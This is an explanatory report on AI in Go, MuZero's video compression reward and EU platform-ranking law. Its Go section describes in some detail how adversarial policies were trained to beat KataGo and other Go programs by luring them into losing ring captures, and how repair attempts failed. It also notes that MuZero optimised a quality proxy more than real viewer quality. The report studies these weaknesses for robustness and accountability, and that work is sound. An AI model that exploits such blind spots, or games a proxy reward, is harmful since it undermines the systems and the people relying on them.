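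Some of the improvement could come from memorisation. In *PGD*, a study of 98,043 professional games, Gao (2022) found that agreement with KataGo's preferred moves rose mainly in the first 50 moves, which are the easiest to prepare. Shin and colleagues argue that memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, when almost every game is new, and among moves that differed from KataGo's first choice. The second result doesn't rule out memorisation, since a player could have memorised KataGo's second choice. The measure of quality also comes from KataGo, so players who study with it may score better partly because they have adopted its judgements.

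Figures for agreement with AI also need a baseline, because players can match an AI's moves without imitating it. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, matches AI's choices more than 37% of the time. In Shin and colleagues' data, professionals since 1950 had matched KataGo's first choice in about 40% of moves. The two figures may be based on different programs and parts of the game, so we can't tell from them whether Shin Jin-seo matches AI more often than earlier players did.

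AlphaGo's influence looks smaller in longer records. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed more than 118,000 games from over four centuries. A 2026 review, *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, reports that research on that record found only a modest and short-lived disruption from superhuman AI. Opening variety had peaked in the early 1980s and was already declining. This decline is compatible with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues measured. If many professionals abandon old openings for the same few new ones, their games depart from the historical record sooner and become more alike.

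*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) reports another timing, based on "tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is how much unsettled groups of stones and contested areas depend on one another. It was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its earlier level. The researchers link the start of the rise to early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone. This explanation is weak, because professionals were still much stronger than those programs. Someone who compared only the averages before and after 2016 would credit AlphaGo with a change that was already under way.

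MuZero learned without human games, so none of these changes reached its training data. A news recommender, by contrast, trains on readers' responses to headlines that editors have rewritten to suit the recommender.

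## KataGo's losses to weak opponents

KataGo, the program that Shin and colleagues used to grade professional Go moves, trains by self-play much as AlphaZero did. Its developer, David Wu, has published most of what DeepMind withheld for MuZero. With *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), he released the code, trained networks and data from a run that took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors (GPUs). Volunteers have lent their computers to a public training run since November 2020. By September 2026, according to KataGo's training site, 1,520 people had contributed 106 million training games, which anyone can look up, and the project had uploaded 958 networks.

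### Points as well as wins

MuZero's reward in Go depends only on who wins, but KataGo's objective also includes the score. In simplified notation, its search maximises the average of

$$\text{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

where $x$ is the final margin in points and $b$ is the width of the board. The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The weight $c$ was 0.5 for the first two days of the 2019 run and 0.4 afterwards. $x_0$ is the margin that the network currently expects, and KataGo resets it before every search. Wu added the score term to make the program more useful for analysing people's games and for playing with a handicap.

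Suppose KataGo predicts that it will win by 10 points on a full-size (19×19) board. With a weight of 0.4, a 10-point win is worth 1, a 29-point win is worth 1.2 and a 9-point loss is worth −1.2. A move that leads to the 29-point win 95% of the time and to the loss otherwise is worth 1.08 on average, so KataGo would choose it over a certain 10-point win, while MuZero would take the certain win.

KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point on the board. Wu included these predictions because the result alone doesn't show which part of the board caused the loss. They speed up training and belong in a description of how KataGo learns, but the ownership predictions don't change how it ranks possible results.

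### An opponent trained to beat one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary started with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its internal parameters.

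The adversary first trained against an early, weak version of KataGo, because a beginner that loses every game learns slowly. As the adversary improved, it moved on to later versions, and then to versions that searched more. Wang and colleagues could do this because the KataGo project publishes its old networks.

The researchers' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the modified program.

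They trained a second adversary against the modified version, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The table gives this adversary's results against the unmodified version. A *visit* is one simulation in the tree search, and the adversary used 600 per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
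| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two figures are imprecise, with only 50 games behind each, but KataGo clearly loses more often than it wins even with that much search.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it (its liberties). The adversary gives up a small group in one part of the board, and KataGo's stones around it join up into a large ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. *Adversarial policies in Go* includes a game annotated by a strong amateur on the team. By move 9, KataGo estimated its chance of winning that game at above 90%. Its estimate typically stays above 99% for most of a game, and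 it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

### Amateurs beat the adversary

The adversary is a poor Go player. *Human games*, a page by the same team, reports that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. That test was slightly unfair to the adversary because it was predicting a human's moves with KataGo's network. But the team also put the adversary on a public Go server for a month, and other novices beat it there. As in rock-paper-scissors, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the adversary.

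Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs trained by self-play. These rates are low partly because the adversary kept predicting the moves KataGo would make, and these programs played differently. People used the strategy much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a professional would almost never lose.

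Others used the ring to beat Leela Zero, ELF, Sai and FineArt. The attack was developed on an open program, but it also worked on FineArt, whose code Tencent has not released. KataGo's score term is unlikely to be the cause of the weakness, because Leela Zero and ELF also lost to the ring and, like most programs trained by self-play, they are trained only to win.

Timbers and colleagues independently trained an opponent against a private copy of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the opponent won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits, the number MuZero uses in board games. Outsiders can't repeat either experiment on MuZero because they don't have its network.

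### Why self-play left the mistake in place

Wu explains the mistake in a forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go*. The network seems to estimate a group's safety by following its stones in every direction and counting liberties until it reaches the ends. A ring has no end, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly. Suppose a ring has 5 liberties and the stones attacking it have 8. If the network counts the ring's liberties three times, it gets 15 against 8 and predicts that it will win a race it is losing.

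This shortcut works in more than 99.9% of ordinary positions, and large rings often survive anyway. Self-play therefore did little to train the network to use a harder method. In the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu was more than 70% confident that the main cause was the shortage of examples where the shortcut fails, combined with a type of network that processes the board in small neighbourhoods.

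Wu had tried to vary the training games. In the 2019 run, KataGo played on different board sizes and under different rules, made some random opening moves, and occasionally branched off to try unlikely moves. But none of this steered games towards large rings.

### What a rating averages over

A rating summarises a program's results against the opponents it has played. Suppose program A wins 90% of its games against each of 999 opponents and 3% against one more, while program B wins 80% against each of the same 1,000.

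| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 89.9% | 80% |
| Worst win rate | 3% | 80% |

A has the higher rating, but B is the better choice if the next opponent may be looking for a weakness. Removing A's difficult opponent from the test would raise its average only to 90%, a gain of about two Elo points. A rating can therefore fail to show this kind of weakness even when the test includes the difficult opponent.

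KataGo's rating games did not include an opponent that exploited its misjudgement of rings of stones. According to the training site, the ratings are based on more than 2.1 million games between KataGo networks, which may inflate them slightly. The site uses a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but networks that share a blind spot are unlikely to expose it in one another. During the 2019 run, a new network also had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one before it could take over self-play. Wu tested the finished program against outside opponents, ELF and Leela Zero, but they misjudge rings too. More games against any of these opponents would have made the rating more precise without revealing the weakness.

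The worst case is harder to measure because nobody can try every opponent. In game theory, a program's *exploitability* is how much more the best possible opponent could gain against it than against perfect play. The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's worst-case win rate at that setting is at most 2.7%. Failing to train a successful adversary would not have shown that none existed.

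*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) found a similar gap in a card game. Programs that were closely matched when they played each other differed by 28 points against opponents trained to exploit them. The study trained only one such opponent for each defence, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-made positions containing rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days. The retrained adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

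In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks, along with two defences of their own. They trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
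| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids. Wu added examples of the gift and the newer rings to the training data in February 2024, but Tseng and colleagues still found a ring attack that beat the May network.

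The December network lost only 27% of games to its ring attacker at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, the research group's summary. The May attacker had trained for longer and played differently, so the lower December figure doesn't mean that KataGo had become weaker by May.

For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but the last one still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original KataGo had lost 97.3% at 4,096 visits, so the defence made attacks harder. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, which limited how many the researchers could include.

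The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The new program learned through self-play and reached the level of top human players. It still lost 78% of games to a retrained ring attacker, so processing the board in small neighbourhoods can't fully explain the losses. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause.

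A 2025 experiment complicates that explanation. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two small networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. The conventional network still lost 70% of its games to the original adversary when play started from 24 openings that already contained rings. Large rings are also rare in human games, so the result better fits Wu's account that a network can fail to learn about rare positions wherever its games come from.

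Their second network, which mixed conventional and transformer layers, lost only 24% of its games, but they did not retrain the adversary against it. KataGo had done even better against the original adversary in 2023, before further training made the attack work again.

KataGo switched to transformers in 2026. Version 1.17, released in July, was the first official release to support them, and the public run began moving its self-play to them in late August. By mid-September, the developers thought training problems were probably holding the new networks back. They describe the transformers as stronger and more efficient than earlier models, which is a claim about average play. Nobody appears to have published a newly trained attack on them.

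### What the record could have listed

KataGo's records are much more complete than MuZero's, but they don't give a clear history of the repair. The training site's dated updates from January 2022 to September 2026 don't mention the ring positions Wu added in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues cite Wu's posts on Discord and Reddit for the details. KataGo's release notes, collected on the page for *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), mostly cover features and bugs. One feature from October 2025, off by default, helps people analyse a game by letting KataGo keep a move it had overlooked and later found when the user steps back to an earlier position.

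Before the attack, a list of known failures could have included large rings, because Wu had tested ELF and Leela Zero a couple of years earlier and found that both programs often misjudged them. The attack showed for the first time that a program could steer games towards these positions and win. A record could also have named the opponents used to calculate each rating, stated that most were other versions of KataGo, and reported whether anyone had trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo.

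Such a search would have taken little compute. The first adversary, which exploited early passing, needed only about 20 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Some methods don't train an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, presents one called MADRID, which searches for game situations that an agent handles badly.

An entry about a search for attacks would need to identify the network and its number of visits. Wang and colleagues found that an attack that worked on the latest KataGo also worked on a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one. Nobody could have listed in advance the gift attack on the December 2023 network, or every ring shape that would still work after a repair. A record could at most have reported that a search of a stated size had found no successful attack on a particular version.

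## MuZero in YouTube's video compression

MuZero's first full-scale business use was compressing videos for YouTube, according to Kahn's *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (2022). DeepMind rewarded the program for improving on its own earlier attempts at the same video, because the task has no opponent and no rules that define a win. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which is separate from YouTube's recommender.

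### Choosing a setting for each frame

A codec is software that shrinks a video for storage and streaming and rebuilds it for playback. YouTube uses the VP9 codec widely, and VP9 has a free implementation called libvpx. For each frame, libvpx picks a quantisation parameter, which is a compression setting from 0 to 255. A lower setting keeps more detail but uses more bits. The operator also sets a target bitrate for the whole video. At 512 kilobits per second, for example, a five-second clip has a budget of 320 kilobytes. The task is to maximise picture quality within that budget.

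The choices depend on one another. If the encoder uses too many bits on a person talking, it has few left for the sports highlights that follow. It also builds many frames from reference frames, so extra bits for one reference frame can improve all the frames built from it. libvpx therefore scans the whole video before it starts encoding. MuZero receives the target, measurements from that scan, and the size and quality of the frames encoded so far. It chooses the settings in order and receives its reward only after the last frame. The discount factor is 1, so the planning horizon is the whole video.

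DeepMind measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\left(\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the compressed ones. Halving this error adds about 3 decibels. PSNR is a proxy for how good a video looks, and it gives an error in a face the same weight as an equal error in a patch of grass.

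### A reward that depends on past attempts

A standard way to enforce a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward for exceeding it, but the right size of penalty differs between videos and between targets. When DeepMind trained a version of MuZero with penalties, it needed more than three times as many bits as libvpx for the same PSNR. Mandhane and colleagues found that version hard to tune, so a better-tuned one might do better. Another option was to reward the program for beating a fixed baseline. In a 2022 patent application, *Training Rate Control Neural Networks Through Reinforcement Learning*, Zhernov, Gu and colleagues argue that a new network would rarely beat the baseline and so would learn slowly or not at all.

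DeepMind instead kept two running averages for every combination of video and target: the program's past PSNR, $\bar P$, and its past overshoot, $\bar O$. Overshoot is the bitrate minus the target, so it is negative when the video comes in under the limit. For an attempt with PSNR $P$ and overshoot $O$, the reward is

$$\begin{cases}\text{sgn}(P-\bar P) & \text{if } O\le 0 \text{ and } \bar O\le 0\\[4pt] \text{sgn}\big(\max(\bar O,0)-\max(O,0)\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

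where sgn is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The formula checks size first, and quality counts only if both the attempt and the average are within the limit. Each average starts at a fixed value, 30 decibels for PSNR and zero for overshoot. After each attempt, the new average is 0.1 times the old one plus 0.9 times the latest result.

Suppose that partway through training, the averages for one video are 38.00 decibels and 10 kilobits per second under the target. The next five attempts might go like this:

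| Attempt | PSNR | Overshoot | Average PSNR beforehand | Average overshoot beforehand | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.20 | −10 | 38.00 | −10 | +1 |
| 2 | 38.31 | −10 | 38.18 | −10 | +1 |
| 3 | 38.20 | −10 | 38.30 | −10 | −1 |
| 4 | 39.00 | +10 | 38.21 | −10 | −1 |
| 5 | 38.20 | −10 | 38.92 | +8 | +1 |

Attempts 1, 3 and 5 could be identical files. The same file earns +1 when the average is 38.00 and −1 once the average has risen to 38.30. Attempt 4 has the best picture but earns −1, regardless of quality, because it newly exceeds the limit. It also raises the average overshoot above zero, so attempt 5 would earn +1 at any quality for getting back under the limit.

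Recomputing one of these rewards requires the formula, the encoded video and the two averages as they stood at that moment. DeepMind trained on 20,000 videos with five possible targets each, which makes 100,000 pairs of averages. If a typical video has 150 frames, the program made perhaps 2.7 million attempts, or about 27 for each pair. As with MuZero's self-play games, repeating the training would probably not reproduce the original sequence of attempts. A log of every attempt's PSNR and overshoot, in order, would be enough to reconstruct all the averages, but DeepMind has not published one.

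The network inputs that Mandhane and colleagues list don't include the averages either, so the network has to predict whether an attempt will beat a number it doesn't receive. The training data come from the latest 50,000 attempts, each stored with the reward it earned at the time. Identical encodings of one video can therefore appear in the data with opposite rewards.

Even the published formula is ambiguous. Mandhane and colleagues describe their pseudocode as equivalent to the equation, but the pseudocode updates the averages before it calculates the reward. On attempt 5, the average overshoot would already have fallen to −8.2, so the program would compare quality and return −1 instead of +1. This order is probably a mistake, because the method in the patent application obtains the past results before it encodes the video. Another difference is that the equation gives zero when an attempt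 exactly matches the average, while the pseudocode and the patent application give +1.

Laterre, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Ranked Reward*, warned against always rewarding ties, because a program could then collect +1 indefinitely by staying at the same level. Their method compares each result with a percentile of the program's recent results and breaks most ties at random.

Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems*, object that a threshold based on pooled results doesn't account for how hard each problem is, so a perfect solution to a hard problem may earn −1. They include DeepMind's method in this criticism, but that method largely avoids the problem by keeping a separate average for each video and target. This requires the program to encode every video several times at every target, which may be impractical for a very large training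 set. Their other objection, that a single past score contains little information about how to improve, does apply to DeepMind's method. On route-planning and scheduling problems, they got better results by having the program plan against the moves of an earlier version of itself.

### Results on test clips

The training videos lasted three to seven seconds and had a resolution of 480p, which is below high definition. Training took 15 hours. DeepMind then tested the program on 3,062 five-second clips from a public set of YouTube videos, each at nine target bitrates from 256 to 768 kilobits per second.

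Mandhane and colleagues also trained an "augmented" agent, whose reward uses PSNR − 0.005 × overshoot in place of PSNR. Suppose one encoding has a PSNR of 38.25 and exactly meets the target bitrate, while another has a PSNR of 38.20 and is 20 kilobits per second under it. The basic agent's reward favours the first. The augmented agent's reward favours the second, because its score is 38.20 + 0.10 = 38.30.

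| | libvpx | Basic agent | Augmented agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits saved at equal PSNR | baseline | 4.72% | 6.28% |
| Bits saved at equal SSIM | baseline | 3.68% | 5.11% |
| Bits saved at equal VMAF | baseline | 0.53% | 1.88% |
| Over the target | 64.00% | 20.34% | 16.10% |
| Over by more than 5% | 6.13% | 2.04% | 2.25% |
| Within 5% of the target | 71.34% | 84.14% | 70.12% |

The augmented agent's headline saving of 6.28% is for quality measured by PSNR, the measure used in its reward. SSIM and VMAF are intended to measure quality as people perceive it, and by VMAF the same encodings save less than a third as much. The program improved more on the proxy than on what viewers would probably notice. DeepMind could have trained it on VMAF instead, which Mandhane and colleagues suggest as future work.

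The size results are more clearly favourable. libvpx exceeded the target in almost two-thirds of cases, though usually by less than 5%, which Mandhane and colleagues consider acceptable in practice. The basic agent exceeded the target far less often and used its budget more fully. The augmented agent left more of the budget unused, as its reward encourages. By subtraction, it finished more than 5% under the target in about 28% of cases, against 14% for the basic agent and 23% for libvpx.

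Some of the savings came from planning ahead. In one clip, libvpx ran short of bits before a scene change near the end, while MuZero had saved some from the first 140 frames. Chenjie Gu, one of the researchers, told Kahn that MuZero often did not follow a common rule of thumb. Engineers usually give extra bits to both the first frame of a scene and a reference frame about ten frames later, but for many videos one of the two was enough.

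During training, MuZero ran 200 simulations of its tree search before choosing each setting. In the tests that produced these results, it skipped the search and chose the setting to which its policy network gave the highest probability, because an encoder can't spend long on each frame. Someone who knew only that YouTube was using MuZero would probably assume that it searched. Mandhane and colleagues don't report how much more the search would have saved.

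### The 4% saving on live traffic

In December 2020, DeepMind's David Silver told Fortune (2020) that early experiments suggested MuZero might save 5% of bandwidth. DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reported an average bitrate reduction of 4% after launch on "a portion of YouTube's live traffic". Anton Zhernov, another researcher, told Kahn that the system was used on most of YouTube's videos. Both descriptions of its use may be accurate, since most videos could still make up a modest portion of viewing.

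DeepMind hasn't said how it measured quality for the 4% figure, so we can't tell whether the system did better or worse on live traffic than in the tests. The figure is less than either agent saved on the test clips if YouTube held PSNR constant, but more than twice the best test result if it held VMAF constant. DeepMind also hasn't said which agent YouTube used, whether YouTube ran the search, what the system was compared with, or how it handled videos longer and sharper than those in the training set.

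The live system also contained rules that the published reward doesn't cover. Gu told Kahn that MuZero did badly on slideshows because it often gave more bits to the transitions than to the slides, even though people look at the slides. YouTube's engineers fixed this with hand-written rules for such videos. Mandhane and colleagues don't mention the problem, and YouTube hasn't published the rules.

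The PSNR formula may explain the mistake. Suppose a slideshow has 90 frames of slides with a squared error of 5 each, and 10 frames of transitions with a squared error of 100 each. The average error is 14.5, and the transitions contribute 69% of it. If the encoder moves bits from the slides to the transitions, so that the transitions' error falls to 80 and the slides' error rises to 7, the average falls to 14.3. PSNR improves by 0.06 decibels, although the slides have 40% more error.

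### One algorithm under a new objective

| | Go | Video compression |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Result of the game | Comparison with past attempts at the same video and target |
| Compared against | The latest version of the network | Averages of its own results |
| Choices | Moves on the board | 256 compression settings |
| Simulations per choice in training | 800 | 200 |
| Search in tests | Yes | No |

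MuZero's Reward Report doesn't mention video compression, although Gilbert and colleagues released it two months after DeepMind announced MuZero's use at YouTube. They expected updates only when DeepMind released a new game-playing program, so the move to YouTube didn't require a revision.

Nobody appears to have written a report on the compression system, though its different reward, networks and owner would justify a separate one. Readers of the existing report would not learn that the algorithm has been used outside the laboratory. DeepMind can't always know about new uses either. Kahn reports that the US Air Force used an open-source version of MuZero to control a spy plane's radar in a 2020 exercise that did not involve DeepMind.

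### What DeepMind and others have published since 2022

Public information about the live system has barely grown. 9to5Google's *DeepMind details AI work with YouTube on video compression and AutoChapters* (2022) reports that DeepMind repeated the 4% figure in July 2022. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) adds that MuZero had begun to help decide how the encoder groups frames and which ones it uses as references. This brought "more bitrate savings", but the company did not quantify them or specify the reward for the new task, so it is unclear whether the 2022 formula still described what the system optimised a year later.

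The public VP9 encoder code hosted by Chromium lets an outside model choose either the compression settings or the grouping of frames, the same two tasks that DeepMind described. Alliance for Open Media's *Add APIs to allow external rate control* (2025) adds a similar connection to the encoder for AV1, a newer codec. A model using this connection can also return −1 for a frame to have the encoder use its built-in rules instead. The AV1 code doesn't include a trained model or a reward, or mention MuZero, so it doesn't show whether YouTube uses MuZero with AV1.

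Other researchers have continued to apply reinforcement learning to the problem. *Reinforced Rate Control for Neural Video Compression via Inter-Frame Rate-Distortion Awareness* (2026), for instance, applies it to codecs that are themselves neural networks, but doesn't describe YouTube's system.

Mirchandani (2026) reports in *YouTube’s next big upgrade could make videos use 30% less data* that YouTube plans to introduce another codec, AV2, in early 2027. Mandhane and colleagues expect their method to work with other codecs, but their networks learned how VP9 responds to each setting and would probably need retraining for AV2. Retraining would start a new set of averages, and the rewards would again depend on them.

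## What European law requires platforms to record about ranking

The companies behind most of the systems described so far chose what to publish about them, but the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires online platforms to explain how they rank what people see. The largest platforms, which at least 10% of the EU's population visits each month, must also assess the harm their ranking might do. Peers's legal summary, *Digital Services Act* (2026), explains that the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services and enforces the rules against them. The Commission's list includes services run by Meta, Google, X and TikTok, and in August 2026 it added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox.

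### What each article of the Digital Services Act demands

| Article | Record | Readers | When it must change | Effects after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Main ranking parameters | Users | When the parameters change; no fixed schedule | No |
| 34 | Risk assessment | Regulators, later the public | Yearly, and before some launches | Yes |
| 35 | Measures against the risks | Regulators, later the public | No separate schedule | Yes, since they must be effective |
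| 37 | Independent audit | The platform and regulators, later the public | Yearly | Only as far as the legal duties cover them |
| 40 | Data and explanations | Regulators and approved researchers | On request | Yes, if the platform has the data |
| 42 | Published risk and audit reports | The public | Within three months of receiving the audit | Whatever remains after redaction |

None of these articles explicitly requires platforms to state the objective their systems optimise. Article 27, whose text appears in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to set out the "main parameters" in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. According to Freshfields' *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, platforms don't have to list every parameter,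 and search engines are exempt.

Such a description can stay accurate while the ranking changes. X could truthfully have written in both 2023 and August 2026 that a predicted reply counts for more than a predicted like, although its weights changed enough between those dates to reverse the order of some posts.

Article 34 is broader, covering risks from a service's design and algorithms "or from the use made of their services". In principle, an assessment should therefore include exogenous feedback, such as political parties posting more attacks because attacks rank well. The platform has to consider how its recommender affects risks to elections, health and children, among others, and keep the assessment's supporting documents for at least three years.

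Besides the yearly assessment, the platform must do one before it launches functions "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed would probably have qualified. It is less clear whether a new value for a single weight counts as a function, and the platform is the first to decide. Since August 2026, X has adjusted some weights about once a month, which is too often for a yearly report to track.

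Article 35 requires a platform's measures against the risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". A company can't show that a measure is effective without evidence of what it changed, but the DSA doesn't prescribe a metric or an experiment.

The platform pays for the Article 37 audit, which checks whether it met its legal duties, but auditors sometimes contradict their clients. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe how Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Scott and Jahangir also caution that the reports and audits don't establish whether companies keep their users safe.

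Article 40 gives regulators access to the most detail. They can demand data and an explanation of a recommender's design, logic, functioning and testing, which together could cover much of what a Reward Report contains. Approved researchers can also request internal data to study systemic risks. Examples in the Commission's 2025 rules on these requests include records of what individual users were shown and the results of experiments on users.

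However, a platform can object that it doesn't have the data, and the DSA has no general requirement to keep an exposure log. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that companies also benefit because Article 40 does not define "data", which they interpret as aggregated, anonymised datasets that they have defined in advance. Daily totals of views per video would not let a researcher correct for position bias or calculate importance weights, because both require records of individual displays.

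A platform may remove confidential information from the reports it publishes under Article 42, but regulators receive the full versions. The European Commission requires a justification for each confidentiality claim and doesn't accept a claim that covers a whole report. Where absolutely necessary, the platform may paraphrase a passage instead of deleting it.

*Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that the effect of these transparency rules depends heavily on the bodies that oversee them. One of these, the European Board for Digital Services, brings together national regulators and publishes a yearly overview of the risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the first overview, urges the Board to examine the platforms' assessments critically and to draw on outside research.

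### TikTok's description of its feed and its risk reports

TikTok's public explanation of its For You feed lists the kinds of information the recommender uses, including what a user likes, shares, skips or watches to the end; details of the video, such as its hashtags; and settings such as language. It says that a user's interactions, including time spent watching, generally matter most, but it gives no weights or formula.

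An internal TikTok document that *The New York Times* reported on in 2021 was more specific than the public explanation. It included a simplified formula that added up predicted likes, comments, plays and playing time, each multiplied by a value, and it listed retention and time spent as the metrics to optimise. The public explanation told users that watching time matters, but not that TikTok was trying to increase it.

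The risk reports cover harm in more detail. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines TikTok's 2025 report, which uses the term "Concentrated Content" for repeated videos on similar themes. TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being even if every video complies with its rules. TikTok therefore documented the feedback loop a year before the Commission's findings on it.

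TikTok grouped this risk with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges in a category called "Online Engagement Risks", and gave the whole category one set of ratings. It rated harm as "Likely" and its severity as "Medium-High", and lowered the overall risk from "Medium-High" to "Medium" after accounting for its safeguards. If feeds became more repetitive while dangerous challenges became rarer, the ratings might not change.

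The main safeguard is "dispersion", in which models avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that may cause problems when repeated. TikTok doesn't disclose how much repetition it allows, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". Isola also objects that TikTok supports its "Medium" rating with figures for videos it removed, although dispersion applies to videos it allows.

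Suppose TikTok removes twice as many videos about self-harm as the year before, while permitted videos about sadness rise from 5 to 20 of every 50 in a teenager's feed. The removal figures would suggest progress even though the feed had become more concentrated. TikTok also judges its user tools by how many people adopt them, which doesn't show whether those people's feeds change.

In its 2026 report, TikTok says it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether this was all the AI-generated video on the platform. They wrote about the figure in December, eight months after the period it covered had ended.

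TikTok has been able to measure the effect of at least some safeguards by comparing users who had them with users who did not. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) recounts Bloomberg's report on an internal review, which found that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. The group included millions of people, among them a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

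Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond one report. Knight Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) compares Meta's and TikTok's EU risk assessments with internal documents from American lawsuits. It finds significant gaps between the safeguards described in the assessments and how well those safeguards worked according to the internal documents. The assessments relied on general descriptions and contained very little evidence that any measure reduced harm. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the campaign groups Liberties and EPD, compares the reports that platforms published in November 2025 with the first set and finds no substantive progress in how platforms handled risks to elections and public debate.

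### Enforcement up to December 2026

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had broken the DSA by failing to assess and limit "rabbit holes". The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a loop in which interacting more with one type of content leads the feed to recommend more content like it. Officials told journalists they knew of no regulator anywhere that had previously taken such action against a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

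Investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos, chosen because they broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. According to Martin, they concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly ask for instead of signals such as viewing time.

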